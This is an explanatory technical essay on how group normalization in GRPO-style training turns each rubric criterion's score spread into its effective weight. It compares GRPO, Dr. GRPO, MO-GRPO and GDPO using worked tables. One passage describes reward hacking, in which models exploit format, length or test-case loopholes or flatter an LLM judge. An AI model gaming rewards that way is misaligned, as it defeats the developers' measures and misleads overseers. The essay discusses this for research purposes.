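# How Reward Variance Sets the Weight of Each Rubric Criterion in Group-Normalized Reinforcement Learning

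## How a rubric score becomes a training update

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or explaining a point of chemistry. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response to a prompt, an outside check assigns the response a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. For math and programming, software can do the check by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code. Software can't check medical advice this way, so developers write a rubric, a list of separate requirements a good response should meet, and have a second language model check the response against each one.

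A rubric normally gives each criterion a weight, so that a correct dose, for example, counts for more than a tidy layout. These weights only partly determine how much each criterion influences training. Before the model is updated, a normalization step compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their scores, which shifts influence toward the criteria on which those responses differ.

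### From checklist to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual form. Each prompt has its own list of k criteria, and criterion j has a weight w_j. A language model acting as judge reads the response and decides for each criterion whether the response meets it, which gives a score c_j of 1 or 0. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response passes, divided by the total weight:

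r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long rubrics and prompts with short ones.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a doctor would start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric for this prompt has two essential criteria (apply the formula correctly, recommend about 150), three important ones, one optional remark and one "pitfall", an error to avoid. In the runs that used the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues gave each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall 0.9. They word pitfalls so that avoiding the error counts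 as a pass. The weights here add up to 5.3, so a response that gets everything right except the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. One that leaves out only the optional remark scores 0.94.

Gunjal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones, with a small OpenAI model as judge. Training with rubric rewards improved the model in both fields. It did best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. They found the fixed weighted sum easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. They also noticed that the weights made little difference. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained without category labels scored 38.8% and one trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%. This is one comparison on one benchmark, and several things could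 explain it, but the result is odd if weights determine how much each criterion counts.

### From reward to update

Gunjal and colleagues turned rewards into model updates using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model, called a value model and usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the expected reward so that training can tell whether a response did better than expected. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each sampled response is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16.

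For each prompt the procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample G rollouts from the current model.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group mean μ from every reward.
4. Divide each result by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

The outcome is the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ, where σ = √( [(r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_G − μ)²] / G )

For each token (word or word fragment) in rollout i, training then computes the direction of parameter change that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by the advantage A_i, which is the same for every token in the rollout. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a strength proportional to the size of A_i. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither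 safeguard changes the advantage.

In one example, a group of four rollouts is graded on a rubric with three criteria, one essential (weight 1.0), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3). The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | 1.00 | +0.25 | +1.31 |
| 2 | essential, important | 0.85 | +0.10 | +0.53 |
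| 3 | essential, optional | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.53 |
| 4 | essential only | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.31 |

Although rollout 4 meets the criterion that holds half of the total weight, training makes it less likely because the other three rollouts scored higher.

The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. If every reward rises by the same amount b, the mean also rises by b, so r_i − μ and σ do not change. In the table, all four rollouts meet the essential criterion, which adds 0.50 to each reward. Removing that criterion without changing the divisor lowers the rewards to 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 and 0 but leaves the four advantages the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant also leaves them the same, because r_i − μ and σ scale by the same factor. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey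 of these algorithms, that normalization also discards absolute quality, so a group of mostly good responses and a group of mostly bad ones can produce near-identical advantages.

The quantity to watch is therefore a criterion's spread, the standard deviation of its scores within one group. For a yes/no criterion that k of the G rollouts pass, the spread equals √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the group passes, and zero when all pass or all fail. In the example, the essential criterion has a spread of 0 and the other two have 0.5 each.

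If every rollout in a group earns the same total reward, σ is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Training software either adds a tiny constant to the denominator or skips the group, and in both cases the prompt contributes nothing to that update. This is common when the reward is a single right-or-wrong mark. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) note that if a model succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. They applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using a Llama model's recorded success rate over 64 attempts at each. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems would yield no update, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. Rubric totals tie less often than single marks, but the rollouts can all get the same mark on any one criterion just as often.

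### Why divide by the standard deviation?

Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial. It lowers the noise in the update and leaves its average direction alone. The division is the disputed part.

The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it sets the step size automatically. Training moves the model's parameters uphill on expected reward, and a long step is safe where the slope changes slowly and risky where it changes fast. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a right-or-wrong reward, whose standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) when the model succeeds with probability p. They prove that, near the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's expected reward (how fast the slope changes) is at most a constant times this standard deviation. A standard rule in optimization sets the step to the inverse of the curvature bound. Dividing by the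 standard deviation does roughly that for each prompt, giving shorter steps where the model succeeds about half the time and longer ones where it nearly always succeeds or fails. An earlier version of the paper presented this account at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same method without division by the standard deviation when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, stays below 0.4. This condition is fairly easy to meet because the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. The assumptions are more restrictive: one correct answer per question, a simplified model, exact gradients, and prompts whose updates do not interfere with one another. In their training run, the last assumption held at the start but weakened later.

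Their experiments suggest that per-prompt division helps when prompts differ a good deal in difficulty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the versions with and without the division performed similarly for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version with it led by about 3 percentage points of training accuracy on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed without closing. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final results of the two versions were statistically indistinguishable over three seeds.

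Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for dropping it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the plain difference as the advantage:

A_i = r_i − μ

Liu and colleagues object that dividing by each group's own standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which they call a difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and also the division by response length. GRPO averages over a rollout's tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and the model drifts toward long wrong answers. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways, Dr. GRPO kept response length under control, made incorrect answers much shorter, and preserved accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the shorter answers are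 mostly evidence about dividing by length and only weak evidence about dividing by the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests the standard deviation more directly and finds that dividing by it generally lowered final performance on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown.

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and k of the G rollouts in a group pass, each passing rollout has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ) and each failing one has −k/(Gσ). Bay and Yearick add up the group's contributions and find that the update points from the failing rollouts toward the passing ones, with a size proportional to σ. Without dividing by σ, the size would be proportional to σ².

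| Passes out of 8 | Relative update size, GRPO (σ) | Relative update size, Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratios within each column matter, because the learning rate can offset any overall scale factor. Both rules give lopsided groups less weight than evenly split ones, but GRPO reduces their weight less. A group with one pass moves the model about two thirds as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. For large groups, Dr. GRPO effectively maximizes the average success rate p, while GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1.

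Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable success probability, with groups of 8. GRPO put 17.0% of its total update into prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. It brought the hardest quarter of prompts to a success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. The simulation involved no language model, so it shows what the formulas imply, not how much a real model would gain. I think dividing or not dividing is a choice about where to direct training effort, and neither is an error.

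### Several criteria, one reward

Gunjal and colleagues add up their criterion scores and then normalize the total. This approach, summed-reward GRPO, is also common outside rubric-based training. Shen and colleagues describe large systems that build one reward from automatic checks, learned reward models and a term for response length. Kimi k1.5, for instance, adds its length term with an explicit weight. The terms are combined before GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation, and the advantage formula does not change. Two more recent methods, GDPO and MO-GRPO, instead normalize each criterion before adding.

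The order matters partly because of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that defeat its purpose. Shen and colleagues describe common forms in which a model exploits loopholes in format, length or test cases to satisfy a fixed rule, or gets high scores from a judge by writing long-winded or flattering answers. GRPO reinforces whatever raises a rollout's reward above its group's average, including reward hacking. Some criteria in a rubric will be easier to game than others, so it matters which ones drive the update.

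When a trainer adds several criteria together before group normalization, the designer's weights alone do not determine how much each one counts. In the four-rollout example, the essential criterion held half the total weight but had no effect on any advantage.

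## Why a criterion's spread becomes its weight

In summed-reward GRPO, each criterion affects the advantage in proportion to its stated weight multiplied by its spread, and the designer controls only the weight. The essential criterion that all four rollouts met had zero spread, so it had no effect on the advantage.

### Splitting the advantage by criterion

Take a group of rollouts and a rubric with K criteria. Let c_ik be rollout i's score on criterion k, w_k the weight the designer assigned, m_k the group's average score on the criterion and s_k its spread. The reward is the weighted sum

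r_i = w₁c_i1 + w₂c_i2 + … + w_K c_iK

A rubric reward is usually this sum divided by the total weight, but the divisor cancels in the advantage, as Yang, Guo and colleagues prove in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

1. The group's mean reward μ is the same weighted sum of the average scores. Subtracting it gives r_i − μ = w₁(c_i1 − m₁) + … + w_K(c_iK − m_K).
2. Normalizing criterion k on its own would give rollout i the score z_ik = (c_ik − m_k)/s_k. Rearranged, c_ik − m_k = s_k z_ik.
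3. Put this into step 1 and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the total reward:

A_i = (w₁s₁/σ) z_i1 + (w₂s₂/σ) z_i2 + … + (w_K s_K/σ) z_iK

Within the group, each criterion's normalized scores z_ik have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the criteria differ in size only through the factor in front. Since σ is the same for every criterion, only w_k × s_k, the criterion's implicit weight, differs between them. If all rollouts score the same on a criterion, z_ik is 0/0, but by step 1 the criterion adds exactly zero.

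Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) state the same identity in a proof in *DVAO*. Their method normalizes each criterion separately, then multiplies it by its implicit weight, w_k s_k, divided by the sum of all the implicit weights. This restores the spread that the separate normalization removed, so the criteria have the same relative weights as in summed-reward GRPO. Only the overall size of the advantage differs, and it is never larger than in summed-reward GRPO, because the spread of a sum never exceeds the sum of the spreads.

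### How closely the advantage follows each reward

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, approach the same effect through correlation. They take several rewards R₁ to R_K, add them up, normalize the total as GRPO does, and ask how strongly the advantage correlates with each reward. Their Theorem 1 gives

Corr(R_k, A) = (σ_k² + X_k) / (σ σ_k)

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of R_k, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_k is the sum of the covariances between R_k and each of the other rewards. R_k includes any stated weight, so σ_k corresponds to w_k s_k. The proof uses the fact that the advantage is the total reward, shifted by a constant and divided by σ. The covariance of R_k with the total reward is the variance of R_k plus X_k. Dividing this by σ gives the covariance of R_k with the advantage, and dividing again by σ_k gives their correlation.

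When the rewards are unrelated, X_k is zero and the correlation is σ_k/σ. Ichihara and colleagues' toy case adds two normally distributed rewards with equal weight. Both have a mean of 1, but their standard deviations are 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.10, so the correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 for the narrow reward and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98 for the wide one. A model trained on this advantage gets very little information about the narrow reward.

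The covariance term matters when rewards conflict. Suppose four of eight rollouts are brief, the other four are complete, and none are both. Brevity has weight 1 and completeness has weight 2. Brevity's implicit weight is positive (0.5), but brief rollouts earn 1 and complete ones earn 2, so the correlation between brevity and the advantage is −1. Training therefore makes the model less brief, even though one criterion rewards brevity. The implicit weight measures how strongly a criterion contributes to the advantage, while the correlation measures whether all the criteria together favor the behavior it rewards.

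Theorem 1 assumes an infinitely large group. For finite groups, Ichihara and colleagues replace the variances and covariances with those computed from the group's own samples. The formula then holds within each group, but its value differs from group to group.

### Pass/fail criteria

Most rubric criteria are yes/no. If a fraction p of the group passes a criterion, its spread is √(p(1 − p)), the formula from the previous section with p in place of k/G. One baseline in *RuACT* (2026), a method for rubric-based training, uses the square of this, p(1 − p), to measure how much a criterion varies within a group.

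Consider eight rollouts and three criteria.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Passes out of 8 | Spread | Implicit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose criteria A, B and C are worth 1, 1 and 3 points. In a group of eight rollouts, rollout 1 passes all three criteria, rollouts 2 to 4 pass A and C, and rollouts 5 to 8 pass only C. The rewards are 5 for rollout 1, 4 for each of the next three and 3 for each of the last four. The standard deviation is 0.70, and the advantages are +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90 respectively. C holds 60% of the stated weight but has no influence on this update, because it adds 3 points to every reward and subtracting the group mean removes them.

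If rollout 8 fails criterion C and nothing else changes, its reward falls from 3 to 0 and the standard deviation doubles to 1.39. Criterion C now has a spread of 0.33 and an implicit weight of 0.99, more than A and B together. Rollout 8 gets an advantage of −2.33, by far the largest in magnitude in the group. This single failure takes C, the heaviest criterion, from no influence to the most influence. It also makes A and B count for less, since the difference in advantage between passing and failing A drops from 1.44 to 0.72.

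### Unequal ranges

Scores with different ranges add a further imbalance that a designer can easily miss. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two equally weighted rewards to train models to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checks the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the right ones. The format reward's spread cannot exceed 0.5, while the correctness reward's spread can reach 3. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), who use the same two rewards in *SAW*, note that a wider range naturally yields a larger standard deviation.

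An invented group of four, the group size Liu, Dong and colleagues used, shows the result.

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.73 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1.21 |

Correctness has a spread of 2.24, compared with 0.50 for format, so its implicit weight is about four and a half times as large. The ranking follows correctness alone. Training encourages rollout 1 most, although its format is wrong, and discourages rollout 4 most, although its format is right.

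Giving all rewards the same range doesn't guarantee them equal weight, because their scores can still vary by different amounts. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn digital sheet music into readable programs. One reward measures how faithfully the program reproduces the music and the other how readable it is, and both score working programs from 0 to 1. Although the ranges match, the paper uses GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately before adding the two.

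### Weights that move

The designer sets w_k once, but s_k depends on the rollouts. The implicit weight therefore changes from one prompt to the next.

Figures from Ichihara and colleagues suggest how large the changes can be. They scored a Llama model's English–Chinese translations for accuracy with BLEURT and for readability with TRank. On social media texts, the standard deviation of the readability score was about 11 times that of the accuracy score (1.047 against 0.096). On speech, it was about 24 times (1.532 against 0.063). With equal stated weights, readability would count for roughly twice as much, relative to accuracy, on speech as on social media. These standard deviations cover all the texts in a domain, not several rollouts for one prompt, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within groups.

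Implicit weights also change during training. As the model learns to meet a pass/fail criterion, its pass rate p approaches 1 and the spread goes to zero. In small groups, the criterion loses influence mostly because fewer groups contain both passes and failures.

| Model's pass rate on the criterion | Spread in a very large group | Chance that all 8 rollouts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.4% |
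| 80% | 0.40 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 92% |

At a pass rate of 95%, two groups in three contain no failure, so the criterion has no effect on their updates. In the remaining third, its spread is at least 0.33, which gives it a good part of its full weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that unanimous criteria are common in rollout groups. When all the criteria are unanimous, the whole group contributes nothing to the update. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains a model and a rubric writer in alternation, finds that such groups almost always come from rubrics whose every criterion the model has learned to satisfy, rather than from rubrics that reject everything.

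He and colleagues tracked the tool-calling rewards during a summed-reward GRPO run. Correctness rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero until correctness had largely stopped improving, then rose rapidly. We would expect this order from the implicit weights. While correctness still varies over a range of six points, format has little weight, and once the correctness scores bunch together, format accounts for most of the remaining variation. The run is not conclusive, because correctness might have been learned first for other reasons, and He and colleagues have no comparison run in which only the ranges differ.

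They measure variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, computed over the whole batch. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, this equals √((1 − p)/p), which is very large when almost nothing passes. At a pass rate of 1% it is about 10, though the standard deviation is only 0.10. The high value they report for format early in training therefore partly reflects how rarely the model got the format right.

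*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a graded reward near its upper limit can keep substantial influence as long as it still varies within groups. In a group of four constructed by He and colleagues, one score sits near 1.0 with leftover noise of about 0.03, and the other is just starting to separate the rollouts by a similar amount. When the scores are summed, the noise exactly cancels the gain of the one rollout that had improved, so its advantage is 0. The highest advantage, +1.63, goes to a rollout that had lucky noise.

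### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO might seem to avoid the problem, since it never divides by a standard deviation. It does not, because the spread does not enter through the division. Without step 3's division by σ, the derivation gives

A_i = w₁s₁ z_i1 + w₂s₂ z_i2 + … + w_K s_K z_iK

Dr. GRPO has the same implicit weights as GRPO and drops only the common factor 1/σ. Ichihara and colleagues derive the correlation between each reward and the Dr. GRPO advantage and get the same formula as in Theorem 1, because rescaling the advantage doesn't change the correlation.

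The equality holds within each group, but the two rules differ over a batch because 1/σ varies between groups. *Plan-R1* (2025), a method for planning trajectories, describes this factor as an importance weight that GRPO implicitly puts on each group, and argues that it can distort training when reward scales encode priorities. For example, a group may have a large standard deviation because some rollouts broke an important rule, and GRPO scales that group down.

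The factor can also protect a narrow reward. Take two groups with the tool-calling rewards, and suppose that the two rewards are uncorrelated.

| | Correctness spread | Format spread | σ | GRPO: correctness, format | Dr. GRPO: correctness, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.97, 0.24 | 2.0, 0.5 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0, 1.00 | 0, 0.5 |
| Both added | | | | 0.97, 1.24 | 2.0, 1.0 |

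In group 1, GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give correctness a coefficient four times as large as format's. Across the two groups, format has 56% of the coefficient total under GRPO and 33% under Dr. GRPO, because GRPO scales up the group in which only format varies.

This may help explain a result in *GDPO*. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling with GRPO and with GRPO minus the division by the standard deviation, five runs each. With the division, 76.33% of the test outputs had the correct format. Without it, 0% did, compared with 4.74% for the untrained model, while average accuracy barely changed (29.26% against 30.18%). Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. The table suggests a more specific cause, that groups in which only format varied had too little influence in the batch, but they did not run a test to separate the two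 explanations.

### Share of variance and credit per pass

Three published descriptions of the same formula, summed-reward GRPO, seem to contradict one another because "how much a criterion counts" can mean two things. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the formula optimizes high-variance rewards and ignores low-variance ones. Wang and colleagues object that it keeps every reward at a fixed relative weight, however close that reward is to its limit. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *CorrGRPO* that the normalization rescales the group "while preserving the relative reward weights in the numerator".

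A criterion's weight can mean its share of variance, the fraction of the variance in total reward across rollouts that comes from that criterion. This share is the covariance of the criterion's weighted score with the total reward, divided by the total's variance. The shares add up to 100%, and each equals the correlation in Theorem 1 multiplied by σ_k/σ.

The other meaning is credit per pass, which is how much a rollout's advantage rises when it passes a criterion instead of failing it. Two rollouts that differ only on criterion k have rewards that differ by w_k, so their advantages differ by w_k/σ. The criterion's own spread does not appear in this expression. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) present it as an advantage of rubric rewards that a missing element changes the reward by exactly its weighted contribution. They trained an 8-billion-parameter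 Llama model on rubrics of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, written from scientific documents, and relied on this property to credit specific parts of an answer.

The eight-rollout group shows both measures, first as it stood and then with rollout 8 failing C.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Share of variance, C unanimous | Credit per pass, C unanimous | Share of variance, one failure on C | Credit per pass, one failure on C |
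|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 65% | 1.44 | 26% | 0.72 |
| B | 1 | 35% | 1.44 | 11% | 0.72 |
| C | 3 | 0% | nobody fails | 63% | 2.16 |

A counts about twice as much as B when measured by share of variance, although the designer gave them equal weights. When measured by credit per pass, A and B are worth exactly the same in both groups, and C is worth exactly three times as much as either.

The two measures are consistent because rare passes get large normalized scores. When half the group passes a criterion, each passing rollout has a normalized score of +1. When only one rollout of eight passes, its score is +2.65. Criterion B's smaller implicit weight multiplies a larger normalized gap between pass and fail, so the spread cancels: w_k s_k × (1/s_k) = w_k. The same cancellation appears in *DVAO*. Jiang and colleagues describe their weights as adapting to variance, but in their formula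 for how the advantage responds to a change in one raw score, the leading factor is w_k divided by a number common to all criteria.

What the model learns depends on how many rollouts carry the credit as well as on its size. For a pass/fail criterion, the pushes add up as in Bay and Yearick's calculation for a single reward. Criterion k moves the model from its failing rollouts toward its passing ones, with a strength of

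w_k × p_k(1 − p_k) / σ

B's push is therefore 44% as strong as A's (0.109 against 0.25), even though a pass on either earns the same reward. Whether this is a fault depends on what training is supposed to maximize. Without σ, which Dr. GRPO leaves out, the push is on average proportional to the gradient of w_k p_k, where p_k is the model's pass rate on criterion k. Summed over the rubric, the update therefore increases the weighted sum of the pass rates, which is the objective the designer specified. The push on a rarely varying criterion is weak because small changes to the model barely affect its pass rate.

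Whether the effect looks like a distortion depends on how we measure weight. If "weight 3" means that one pass on this criterion is worth three passes on a criterion with weight 1, summed-reward GRPO applies it exactly. A medical rubric might have a heavily weighted criterion against dangerous doses that the model nearly always meets. That criterion is absent from most updates, which is fine, because it counts at full weight as soon as a rollout fails it, as C did above.

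Giving a criterion a weight of 3 does not give it three times as much of the training effort, even if the designer intends that. Criteria that the model passes half the time take up most of the update. If only one rollout in a hundred passes a hard criterion, then 92% of groups of eight contain no pass, and the criterion adds nothing to the spread of rewards in those groups, whatever its weight. The argument from the objective is weaker here, because the objective's slope only describes the effect of small changes, and a criterion that improves slowly now may have the most to gain over a whole training run.

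*MetaRubric* (2026) adds that under fixed weights, the criteria a model has mastered "keep their share of the reward", a description that fits neither measure. It is true of the reward but not of the advantage, which discards whatever all the rollouts have in common. In the eight-rollout group, C supplies three of the five points that the best rollout earns, but it supplies the same three points to every rollout and so adds nothing to the advantage.

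When the criteria have unequal ranges, the one with the larger range counts for more by both measures. Moving from the worst correctness score to the best adds 6/σ, while moving from bad format to good adds only 1/σ. This difference comes from the scale the designer chose, which anyone can see and correct before training starts.

Hu and colleagues' example shows why the measures need to be kept separate. In a group of four rollouts with three rewards, one reward has a variance of 14.17, which is 91.1% of the variance of the total. They conclude that this reward dominates the divisor, and they propose a divisor built from correlations so that the smaller rewards also affect the size of the update. The new divisor does not change the relative credit per point of each reward, because all the rewards in the group still share one divisor.

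Normalizing each criterion separately removes s_k from the implicit weight, which evens out the criteria's influence, but it also changes their relative credit, because the credit per pass becomes w_k/s_k. In the eight-rollout group, a pass on A would earn 2.00 and a pass on B 3.02, although the designer weighted them equally. Criteria can have both equal influence and equal credit per pass only when they have the same spread.

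## The case for giving every criterion equal influence

MO-GRPO (2025) and GDPO (January 2026, later published at ICML) both normalize each criterion before adding the criteria together, so a criterion's spread no longer affects its implicit weight. The two methods are nearly the same, but they were proposed for different reasons. Ichihara and colleagues, who proposed MO-GRPO, object that summed-reward GRPO lets a model improve on one reward at the expense of the others. They want every reward to contribute evenly without hand-tuned scales. Liu, Dong and colleagues, who proposed GDPO at NVIDIA, object that adding rewards first gives very different responses the same advantage, so training treats them alike.

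### MO-GRPO

For each prompt, MO-GRPO works as follows.

1. Sample G rollouts and score each one on all K criteria.
2. For each criterion k, subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's spread. This gives z_ik, rollout i's normalized score on criterion k.
3. Add up the normalized scores: A_i = z_i1 + z_i2 + … + z_iK.

The sum is the advantage, with no designer weights and no later rescaling. In the code, Ichihara and colleagues add 0.0001 to each criterion's spread, so a criterion on which all rollouts agree contributes 0 instead of the undefined 0/0.

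Giving every criterion equal influence would change the weighting in the four-rollout tool-calling group from the previous section, where correctness had a spread of 2.24 and format a spread of 0.50.

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Summed-reward GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +1.21 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.73 | +1.45 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −1.21 | −0.34 |

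The rollout that does reasonably well on both rewards now comes first. Rollout 4, which has the worst tool call in the group but the right format, moves ahead of rollout 3. In this group, correct format is worth as much as 4.5 points of correctness under MO-GRPO, compared with one point under the summed reward.

Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 2 describes the general effect. It is the counterpart of their Theorem 1 and gives the correlation between reward R_k and the MO-GRPO advantage:

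Corr(R_k, A) = (1 + Z_k) / √(K + Y)

Z_k is the sum of the correlations between R_k and each of the other rewards, and Y is the sum of Z_k over all K rewards. The proof takes three steps.

1. Each normalized score has variance 1, so the variance of their sum is K plus the correlations between them, or K + Y.
2. The covariance of R_k with its own normalized score is σ_k. Its covariance with another reward's normalized score is σ_k times the correlation between the two rewards. Together these make σ_k(1 + Z_k).
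3. Dividing by σ_k and by √(K + Y), the standard deviations of R_k and of the advantage, gives the formula.

If the rewards are uncorrelated, Z_k and Y are zero and every reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its spread. In Ichihara and colleagues' toy case, where the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations change from 0.20 and 0.98 to 0.71 for both. Like Theorem 1, this result assumes an infinitely large group.

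When there are only two rewards, they have the same correlation with the advantage, even if they are related to each other. If ρ is the correlation between the rewards, the formula reduces to √((1 + ρ)/2) for both, so conflict between them lowers both correlations equally. At ρ = −0.9, each reward's correlation with the advantage is only 0.22, and the advantage's standard deviation falls to 0.45, compared with 1.41 for unrelated rewards.

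Ichihara and colleagues showed this in an instruction-following test, training 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on two opposing rewards: a learned quality score that tends to favour long answers, and a length score that is highest when the answer is within 10% of a reference answer's length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left them at 5.51 and 0.44. The Llama model showed the same pattern. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting model the best outcome when both rewards matter and conflict. Staying there protects the weaker reward, but a model that had learned almost nothing would have much the same scores.

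### Rescaling a reward changes nothing

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that the MO-GRPO advantage stays the same if the designer multiplies any reward by a positive number or adds a constant to it. Replacing R_k with a·R_k + b changes its mean from μ_k to a·μ_k + b and its standard deviation from σ_k to a·σ_k. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a.

Summed-reward GRPO has no such protection. Suppose response a does better on reward 1, response b does better on reward 2, and a has the higher total. If the designer multiplies the rewards by a₁ and a₂, the ranking reverses once

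a₂/a₁ > (R₁(a) − R₁(b)) / (R₂(b) − R₂(a))

For rollouts 1 and 2 in the table above, the right-hand side is (3 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 2. Awarding 3 points for correct format instead of 1 puts rollout 2 ahead but doesn't change the MO-GRPO column.

Equal influence is useful when differences in scale are accidental, such as when one reward model scores from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1. But rubric designers normally give a criterion more points to make it matter more, and MO-GRPO harmfully removes the effect of those points along with the accidental differences. If the weights in the sodium bicarbonate rubric from the first section multiply the scores before normalization, the correct dose at 1.0 and the optional remark at 0.3 have equal influence whenever both scores vary.

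### GDPO

GDPO applies the designer's weights after the normalization, so the normalization cannot remove them. It then adds a step over the whole batch, the set of all rollouts for all prompts in one round of training.

1. Sample G rollouts for each prompt and score them on all K criteria.
2. Normalize each criterion within its group, as MO-GRPO does.
3. Multiply each normalized score by its weight and add: S_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w_K z_iK.
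4. Subtract the mean of S over the batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

GDPO differs from ordinary GRPO by only a few lines of code. Liu, Dong and colleagues print the two versions side by side and provide implementations for three training libraries. GRPO applies the weights to the raw scores before normalization, so the spread of each criterion's scores in effect multiplies its weight again, whereas GDPO applies the weights to the normalized scores. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, in the documentation for its TRL training library, gives the same formulas and a single setting that switches GDPO on.

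When all criteria vary and are uncorrelated, GDPO gives each criterion a correlation with the advantage of w_k / √(w₁² + … + w_K²). For the seven criteria in the sodium bicarbonate rubric, the correlation is 0.48 for each essential criterion, 0.43 for the pitfall, 0.33 for each important criterion and 0.14 for the optional remark. MO-GRPO would give every criterion a correlation of 0.38.

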